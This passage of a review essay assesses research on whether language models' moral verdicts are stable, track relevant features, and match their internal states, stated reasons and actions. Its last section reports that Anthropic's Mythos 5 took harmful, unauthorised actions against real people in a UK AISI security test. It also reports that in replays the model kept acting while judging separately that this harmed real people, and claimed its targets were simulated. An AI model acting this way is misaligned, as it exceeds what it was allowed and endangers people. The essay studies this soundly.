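That gives eight versions of each of the 50 dilemmas, or 400 stories in total. In one dilemma, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park, which would improve its facilities but keep residents out for a while. In the avoidable version, residents would keep their park if Noor did nothing. In the unavoidable version, they would lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction there.

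Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people to rate a subset of ten dilemmas with mild harms. People found the main character's conduct less permissible when the harm was avoidable (by 0.24 points) and when it was a means to an end (by 0.09 points). Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not rate causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same overall pattern.

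This is evidence that the models' ratings followed morally relevant features. But the stories mark those features with stock phrases, such as "as a means to" and "would still happen because of", and the models could have reacted to the phrases instead. GPT-4's behaviour adds to the doubt. It did not reliably distinguish means from side effects while writing the stories, so Fränken and colleagues had to generate the two kinds separately, yet its ratings of the finished stories did distinguish them. Perhaps recognising a means is easier than inventing one, or perhaps the phrase was enough to separate the two kinds. Wording each feature in several ways, and using the same phrases where they have no moral importance, would help to decide whether the models followed the features or the phrases.

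### Small edits to real stories

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran a much larger invariance test on Reddit stories. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce 11 edited versions of each of 2,939 posts, and four other models gave 129,156 verdicts on who was at fault in the edited posts. A verdict counts as a flip if it differs from the same model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

Three superficial edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about unusually warm weather. Two edits, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva call changes of point of view, rewrote the post without the forum's language, one in the first person and the other in the third. Six persuasive edits each added a remark such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The last column of the table shows how often the model's three verdicts on the unedited post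 were not all the same.

| Model | Superficial edits | Point of view | Persuasive edits | Own inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Superficial edits seem to have a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they make little difference beyond the models' own inconsistency. That conclusion is too strong for at least GPT-4.1, whose verdicts flipped almost twice as often after a superficial edit as its inconsistency figure would suggest. The inconsistency figure also overstates how often verdicts would flip without an edit, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new run has to differ from the most common verdict. If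 a model wavers between two verdicts on a post, the chance of a flip without any edit is only about one third to two thirds of the inconsistency figure, or roughly 3% to 5.5% on average. Part of the edits' effect could be legitimate, since a removed sentence may have contained something relevant.

A low flip rate is evidence of a learned norm only if the model also responds to decisive facts. A model that always blamed the other person would have a flip rate of zero. The persuasive edits come closest to testing this, because some of them add real evidence. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" suggests a pattern of bad behaviour. But none of these remarks should settle a case, so it is unclear how often they should change the verdict.

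Adding a self-defence to the narrator's account unexpectedly raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator, by 1.9 percentage points over all the posts. In one post from the study, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks him to make her an Earl Grey, and he tries to talk her out of it. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the edit replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Claude now found him "paternalistic", although he had done the same thing in both versions.

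### Is a change of narrator irrelevant?

The 24.3% for changes of point of view counts as a failure only if the choice of narrator has no bearing on the case, which is debatable. If Ana reports that Ben told her to forget about the money, a reader has only her word for it, but the reader can treat the same report from a neutral narrator as fact. A careful judge might reach a different verdict about the same events because the neutral account is better evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even their careful rewrites can subtly change how deliberate an act seems.

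Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and found that all of them preserved the central conflict. If verdicts still change, a person who tells a story in the right style gets a better judgment than someone who did the same thing but describes it awkwardly.

An experiment could test whether models discount what interested parties say or react to style. If they discount it, changing the narrator should matter only when the verdict depends on the narrator's word. The change should stop mattering if the first-person version adds that the other person confirms every detail. If it still flipped as many verdicts with that addition, the models would be reacting to style.

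The existing figures can't show how changing the narrator affects verdicts, because they mostly reflect other changes to the posts and prompts. The first-person rewrite keeps the original narrator, removes the Reddit language and ends with "Am I at fault?" It flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrite. The models also received different instructions and answer labels for the rewritten posts. They judged whether the original narrator was "the asshole", but whether the narrator of the first-person rewrite was "at fault" or "in the wrong". A person can be within their rights and still behave like an asshole, so many of the flips may be reasonable answers to a different question. Comparing the first-person and third-person rewrites directly, with the same labels, would isolate the narrator's effect.

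### The same story in another answer format

Changing the format is a cleaner test because it can leave the story untouched. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three structured formats on a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. In the first, the model gives its verdict and then explains it; in the second, it explains first; and in the third, most of the instructions move to the system prompt, a separate field for standing instructions. On average, any two formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

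They conclude that format matters more than anything else they varied, but the samples are not comparable. They tested the formats on equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other person, and those verdicts are by far the most stable. The format sample therefore has a much larger share of unstable cases, and agreement on an ordinary mix of posts would probably be higher than 67.6%. Even so, the GPT-4.1 results show that a model can be very consistent in one format without having a stable view of the case. It gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of posts, but moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts on 100 unedited posts.

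When the models received only the story, with no instructions, they rarely condemned anyone. The share of answers that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the answers to unedited posts contained no verdict. The exact shares are unreliable because GPT-4.1-mini sorted the answers into categories and matched human raters only about half the time. It agreed with them much more closely on whether the narrator was to blame at all.

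Reasoning at length before answering made the models' verdicts only slightly more consistent across formats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats on 69.2% of posts when it reasoned at length first, and on 67.8% when it did not. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did so on 61.3% of posts, compared with 58.6% for its ordinary counterpart, V3.

An answer format can make a model appear to have moral preferences that it does not have. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups, and the model chooses between "Case 1" and "Case 2". A researcher can calculate from many such choices whether the model prefers to save, for example, the young or the old.

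Oh and Demberg repeated the study with 50,000 dilemmas and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and found virtually the same preferences. Then they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. When they instead kept the original labels but put "Case 2" first, the model strongly favoured whatever "Case 1" contained.

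Takemoto's method did not distribute the groups evenly between the two answer labels, so a model that always chose (B) could appear to have moral preferences. If (B) saved the younger group in 60% of the dilemmas, for example, that model would seem to favour the young. When Oh and Demberg generated balanced dilemmas, some models' preferences disappeared and their choices looked random.

Oh and Demberg also report that accuracy stayed high in all formats when the considerations did not conflict. That fits the contrast between simple and complex cases. When all the considerations favour one option, they can outweigh a model's habit of choosing (B), but when they are nearly balanced, the habit determines the answer. The high accuracy doesn't show that the model had learned the norms in the simple cases, because a strong surface pattern would also produce the same answers after the labels changed.

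### Unrelated smells and picnics

Another way to test invariance is to add something that could influence a moral judgment but isn't a reason for it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A pleasant text might describe a picnic, and an unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties.

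One study put a text before each moral question and measured how much the probabilities of the model's answers changed. The questions came from the clear and ambiguous scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues, 500 everyday situations from Delphi's training data, and 250 Reddit stories. The models were GPT-4.1 and three small models with three or four billion parameters each.

In the ambiguous scenarios, the distractors changed the probabilities by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points. Even in the clear scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, became an average of 30 points less likely to choose the better action after unpleasant texts.

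Most of that drop probably wasn't caused by the text's unpleasantness. Unpleasant texts made models at most about 9 points less likely to choose the better action than neutral texts did. A neutral text must therefore have lowered Llama's figure by about 20 points too, so almost any extra text made it less likely to choose the better action. For Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, the unpleasantness itself seems to have mattered. On the everyday situations, unpleasant texts raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no text and by 53 points compared with neutral texts.

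On the Reddit stories, the distractors shifted some verdicts by up to 28 points, but in no consistent direction. These figures are changes in probability, and many would not change the verdict, such as a fall from 95% to 75%. The models also had to answer the short scenarios without reasoning first.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used the same 30 texts and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases and asked for the morally relevant features of each. Then they repeated the task with a distractor, with added irrelevant details, or after an unrelated chat. They converted the original and repeated lists into numbers that represent their meaning and calculated how similar the numbers were. The lists often changed in length, but their content stayed similar enough to pass a threshold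 the researchers had set in advance.

The newer models may be better than the small ones that Shaw and colleagues tested. The two experiments also measured different things, so both results could hold for the same model. A model's list of features doesn't show how much weight it gives each one. It could list the debt and the medicine both times, but give the debt more weight after reading about a foul smell and change its verdict.

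Models could also rely on surface patterns because of how Kilov and colleagues made their cases. They scored the cases with a dictionary of words that people associate with moral concerns, and preferred those with the highest scores. The cases are therefore probably full of words such as "betray" or "protect". A model that identified features by looking for such words would still find the same features if the case followed a paragraph about a picnic. Kilov and colleagues assume, based on earlier research, that models identify the right features in the undisturbed cases, so their own test covers only invariance.

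### People fail such tests too

Human moral behaviour also depends on things that should not matter. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. If people are morally competent despite this, an occasional failure can't show that a model is not. Critics have questioned whether those experiments are sound, but few would claim that people are perfectly consistent.

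This reply rules out perfect invariance as the standard. It doesn't show that models fail in the same way or as often as people do. The smell and noise experiments measured whether people helped someone, whereas Shaw and colleagues measured the probabilities of a model's answers to written questions, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. There is also evidence that models and people fail differently. Oh and Demberg cite research in which typos and random letter changes altered models' survey answers, although people are known to ignore such changes. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was turned round.

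A fair comparison would give people and models the same stories, edits and answer options. It would also need to measure how often people change their answers when nothing else has changed. The control group in Chen and colleagues' experiment gives only a rough idea of this, because its members answered twice in one session and could remember their first answer, whereas a model starts afresh each time. Researchers could ask people again some weeks later, or show each version to a different group. With separate groups, however, they could measure only the average shift, not how many individuals would have changed their verdict.

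The test should also compare one model with one person. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather will rarely flip the majority verdict of a hundred people, because individual changes in opposite directions cancel out. Comparing a single model with that majority would make people look more consistent than they are.

Finally, the human baseline has to consist of people's own answers. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which language models had contributed to up to 45% of the responses to an online survey. A baseline collected through an online survey could therefore partly measure how language models respond to the edits.

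## Do a model's internal states, stated reasons and actions fit its verdicts?

A model's internal states, stated reasons and actions fit its verdicts only partly, and most measurements are too coarse to show how closely. Small open models have distinct internal patterns for care, fairness and other moral concerns, and in at least one model, changing such patterns changes the verdicts. The reasons models give sound much the same across dilemmas. In one serious incident, a model took actions of a kind that it often called harmful when researchers asked it separately. This evidence matters because moral competence requires that the relevant considerations produce the verdicts, and verdicts alone don't show what produced them.

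### Reading moral concerns off a network

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact about the text from those numbers alone. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

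Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training the probe adjusts $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe works on new texts, the activation contains the information in an easily readable form. One can picture the weights as an arrow from the activations of neutral texts towards those of, for example, texts about care.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained such probes on three open models with 1.5 to 7.3 billion adjustable values. The models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Each layer got one probe for each of six moral foundations (the five in the Moral Composition Arena plus liberty). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 moral sentences per foundation and paired each with a neutral sentence of similar length and topic. Reblitz-Richardson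 used 32 pairs per foundation for training and eight for testing.

The probes classified nearly all the test sentences correctly, though there were only 16 per foundation. In the smallest model, the six arrows were on average about 75 degrees apart, where 0 means identical and 90 means nothing in common. Six probes for non-moral features, such as tense and sentiment, were almost exactly at right angles. So the model distinguishes the moral concerns, but their patterns partly overlap. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open the possibility that the overlap reflects the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to carry, rather than anything moral.

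### How much of a dilemma lies in its parts?

Reblitz-Richardson then had the same Claude model write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony. Training a new probe for each pair to distinguish its dilemmas from matched neutral texts gave 15 more arrows.

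To compare a dilemma with its parts, imagine the arrows for care and authority lying flat on a table. The arrow for the care–authority dilemmas starts at the same point and may rise above the surface. Light from directly overhead casts its shadow on the table. If the arrow has length 1, the score is the square of the shadow's length:

$$S = \lVert \text{shadow} \rVert^2 = \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the arrow and the table. An arrow flat on the table scores 1, which would mean that the dilemma's direction is entirely a mixture of its two components. An upright arrow scores 0. The average scores for the smallest model, converted into angles, were as follows.

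| Compared with | Score $S$ | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma's own two foundations | 0.118 | 70° |
| Two foundations that the dilemma does not involve | 0.044 | 78° |
| What chance would give | 0.001 | 88° |

The dilemma arrows therefore score 2.7 times as high with their own components as with unrelated ones. These figures come from the layer where each dilemma scored highest, which exaggerates them a little. Averaged over all layers, the scores were 0.091 for a dilemma's own components and 0.039 for unrelated ones, and the ratio was similar in the largest model. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar arrows than those that didn't.

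But about 88% of each dilemma's direction lies outside the plane spanned by the directions for its two moral foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". The experiment can't support a conclusion that strong. The dilemmas are short narratives, while the sentences about single foundations are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson elsewhere attributes much of the 88% to this difference in style. Each dilemma probe also learned more than 2,000 weights from only 16 pairs of texts, so some of the 88% is probably noise.

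In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of arrows for the same six foundations from published moral vignettes, which involve no conflict. In the largest model, the two arrows for a single foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. The square of the cosine is therefore at most 0.044, so by the measure used for the dilemmas, less than 5% of one arrow lies along the other. This comparison is rough, because there were only five vignettes per foundation and Reblitz-Richardson calculated these arrows by a different method. Still, a large remainder evidently doesn't require a conflict. A better comparison would use a probe trained on narratives that are written in the style of the dilemmas but involve only one foundation. If its arrow lay much closer to the original one than the dilemma arrows do, the conflict could account for the rest of the gap.

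Both foundations contributed almost equally to the part of the arrow that lies in the plane, and Reblitz-Richardson takes this as a sign that the model represents both moral claims without deciding between them. But Claude wrote every text to involve both foundations, so one would expect equal contributions anyway. The probes also learned only to tell moral texts from neutral ones. They can detect that the nurse's story concerns care and authority, but they were never trained to detect whether she did wrong, and nobody asked these models for a verdict. In the Arena, ratings of two separate acts predicted the rating of the person quite well. This is compatible with the probe result, because the probes detect what a text is about, while the Arena ratings concern how good a model judges someone to be.

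### Changing the internal state

A probe alone can establish only a correlation, so the information it reads from a model's activations may play no part in the verdict. From the activations for Ana's story, a probe could probably detect that she owed the money by June, but the model might give the same verdict if the month were March. To test whether an internal pattern affects the verdict, researchers can change the pattern while leaving the text alone. If the verdict changes, the pattern has some causal influence on it.

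Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how added context changes models' verdicts on dilemmas. They took 302 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, each with one option that breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. They added context that spelled out the good consequences, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Across 22 models, these additions typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option.

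For the intervention they used one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They calculated how each kind of context changes the model's activations on average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,\big(h(v_i)-h(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i r_i}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha s$$

Here $x_i$ is the original scenario and $v_i$ is the version with context. The weight $r_i$ is how much the context raised the model's probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the probability did not rise. Sauter and Schirmer then added a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction $s$ to the activation $h$ while the model read new scenarios, and rescaled the result to the original length of $h$.

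On 32 scenarios not used in the calculation, positive values of $\alpha$ increased the effect of the context, while negative values reduced it and, when large enough, reversed it. The model's scores on tests of general ability fell by only one to three percentage points, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. These results are direct evidence that something in the model's internal state influences its verdicts on hard cases.

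The direction's meaning is less certain. The weights $r_i$ are larger for scenarios in which the context made the model more ready to break a rule, so $s$ may partly represent a general readiness to break rules. If so, subtracting $s$ would make the model stricter about everything, including stories in which the hostages are strangers. One test is to subtract the direction for family ties from the original stories. If it represents only family ties, the verdicts on strangers should hardly change.

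It's also debatable which of these shifts a good judge would make. A family tie is plausibly a modifier, because it may strengthen the reason to help. "Terrified screams" make the hostages' fear vivid, but a reader already knew that hostages are afraid. In a survey of 132 people, family ties affected verdicts most and spelled-out consequences least, whereas most models responded most to consequences. Models that agreed with people about the original scenarios did not reliably change their verdicts where people did. The survey covered only 20 scenarios, so the figures for individual models are unreliable, but they illustrate how a model could match people's verdicts and still respond to different considerations.

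Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to test a larger set of interventions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. In 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a direction in the activations for each of five moral foundations and pushed the activations along it. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers to questions about that foundation changed almost in proportion to the size of the push. This figure somewhat overstates how regular the effect is, because they chose the layer for each test by how regularly the answers responded.

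They also compared models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The directions existed before this training, but the training changed how much they affected the answers. Afterward, the same push moved the Qwen models' answers a quarter to half as much as before, and Llama-3.1-8B's more than three times as much. So even when a model represents a moral concern clearly, how much that representation affects its answers can vary a good deal.

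A questionnaire about general values is closer to the building blocks than to complex cases. Pushing a model towards care may make it agree more strongly that compassion matters, but that doesn't show whether it would now excuse Ana for buying the medicine. An intervention on Ana's story would be more informative if it targeted Ben's release of the debt. Researchers could find the direction that separates stories with a valid release from stories without one, then subtract it while the model reads that Ben has cancelled the debt. If the model uses the norm about debts, it should return to the verdict "wrong", and its judgments of Ana's lie should not change.

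### Reasons that sound alike

A model's stated reasons are easier to collect than its activations, and they should vary with the facts of the case if those facts produce the verdict. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the runaway trolley, a broken promise, and the Heinz dilemma about a drug for a dying wife. They asked for plain answers, step-by-step reasoning, and answers in the role of a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses.

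Other language models then sorted the responses by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. At stage 1 people want to avoid punishment, at stage 4 they appeal to law and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 they appeal to abstract principles such as rights and human dignity. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% for people. About half of people reason at stage 4.

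The profiles were also nearly identical across the six dilemmas. The average stage ranged from 5.28 for a story about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency, exceeded 0.90. Kasat and colleagues call the responses "logically indistinguishable" and suggest that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning but not the reasoning itself. They call this moral ventriloquism.

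Stage labels are too coarse to support the first claim, because an answer that appeals to the wife's right to life and one that appeals to the duty to keep one's word could both be stage 5. As Kasat and colleagues describe the calculation, a high intraclass correlation mainly means that the same models score highest on every dilemma.

A style learned in training could plausibly explain the uniformity. Companies train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and raters may well reward talk of dignity and fairness. The scoring models were trained similarly, so they may score this style at a high stage. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. As a partial check, they use a model trained for programming, Qwen3-30B Coder, which they say uses fewer moral words and reaches lower stages. But its published average is 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size from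 the same family, so the check supports their explanation for the vocabulary but not for the stages.

A uniform style doesn't show that the verdicts are arbitrary. A lawyer can write every letter in the same formal language and still give each client different advice. So Kasat and colleagues also compared the reasons with the choices. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 if two classifications are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other:

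$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(k-1)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses, $k$ the number of categories in the smaller classification, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the observed combinations depart from chance. The result was 0.61, a fairly strong association. Some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues classified as lower-stage.

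They treat such mismatches as logical incoherence, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person at any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug. A high-stage reason for obeying the law is therefore coherent. A match is also weak evidence that the reason led to the choice, because a model could choose first and then produce a reason that fits. Kasat and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that the written reasoning of language models can omit the features of a prompt that determined the answer. A more direct test would change one decisive fact, such as Ben's release of the debt, and check whether the stated reason and the verdict change together.

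### Reasons that change from step to step

Models seem far less uniform within a single answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge 1,200 short scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five moral theories (Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement). The theory with the most points counted as dominant.

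The dominant theory changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of answers kept the same one throughout. The dominant theory at each step averaged only about 24 to 29 points, where an even split would give 20, so a small change in wording could produce a switch. The models were still steadier than if the dominant theory at each step were drawn at random from three equally likely ones, in which case it would change 67% of the time and stay the same throughout about 4% of answers.

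Huang and colleagues checked the point allocations against human ones and found an average cosine similarity of 0.859. However, this measure can be high even when a scorer ignores the text. A scorer that always gave every theory 20 points would have a similarity of 0.82 with the paper's example allocation of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

Human and automatic ratings of whether the switches are logically justified differ almost completely. People who read the switches considered 94.4% of them justified. The scoring model's average rating for Llama's answers was only 0.191, on a scale where 1 means that every switch is justified. Answers without a switch automatically get 1, and these were 17.7% of Llama's answers, so they account for 0.177 of the average. The scoring model must therefore have rated almost no switch as justified.

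Switching isn't necessarily a fault, because if Ross was right that several kinds of duty matter, a careful judge of Ana's case would consider her promise, then her son's health, then what her lie reveals about her honesty. In a separate test on six OpenAI models, accuracy was 60.8% when the models reasoned in steps and could use any theory, and 53.4% when they had to keep to one. The second figure is an average over five theories, including one based on bargaining between self-interested people, so it may be lower partly because of a poor choice of theory.

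However, the models were easier to sway when their answers had switched between theories. Huang and colleagues argued against 40 answers in three ways each, and the models changed or modified their position in 88.3% of attempts when the answer had switched theories, compared with 68.3% when it had not. The difference was clearest for arguments about consequences. The answers that switched may have concerned more finely balanced cases, in which a new argument should carry more weight.

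Huang and colleagues also looked for the theories inside the two open models. Linear probes predicted the scorer's allocation of points 17% to 22% better than the step number alone did. They then intervened by adding a direction that separates steady answers from switching ones. Before the intervention, steady answers were more accurate than switching ones by 2.8 percentage points in Qwen and 1.3 in Llama. With it, they were 4.0 points more accurate in Qwen and 0.2 points less accurate in Llama. These changes are small, and compression may have caused some of the difference, because Huang and colleagues ran the altered models in compressed form but not the originals. The experiment gives little reason to think that the written theories guide the verdicts in any uniform way.

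### When a model acts against its own answer

Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often acted against its own answers in simulated replays of a real incident. In July 2026, it had taken harmful, unauthorised actions against real people during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation and added evidence that the people affected were real and outside the test. When asked separately, the model increasingly answered that continuing would harm real people, yet it usually continued when allowed to resume the task. Five of the other six models in this comparison showed a similar gap, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question. The case clearly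 shows that a model can give the correct verdict when asked and still act against it. The model may still have learned a norm against harming people, since people also break norms that they sincerely accept. Mythos 5 often wrote, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated, so it may have been mistaken about the facts rather than about whether harm is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of the training. All these replays are variations on a single incident, so they can't show how often a model acts against its verdicts in ordinary conflicts such as Ana's.
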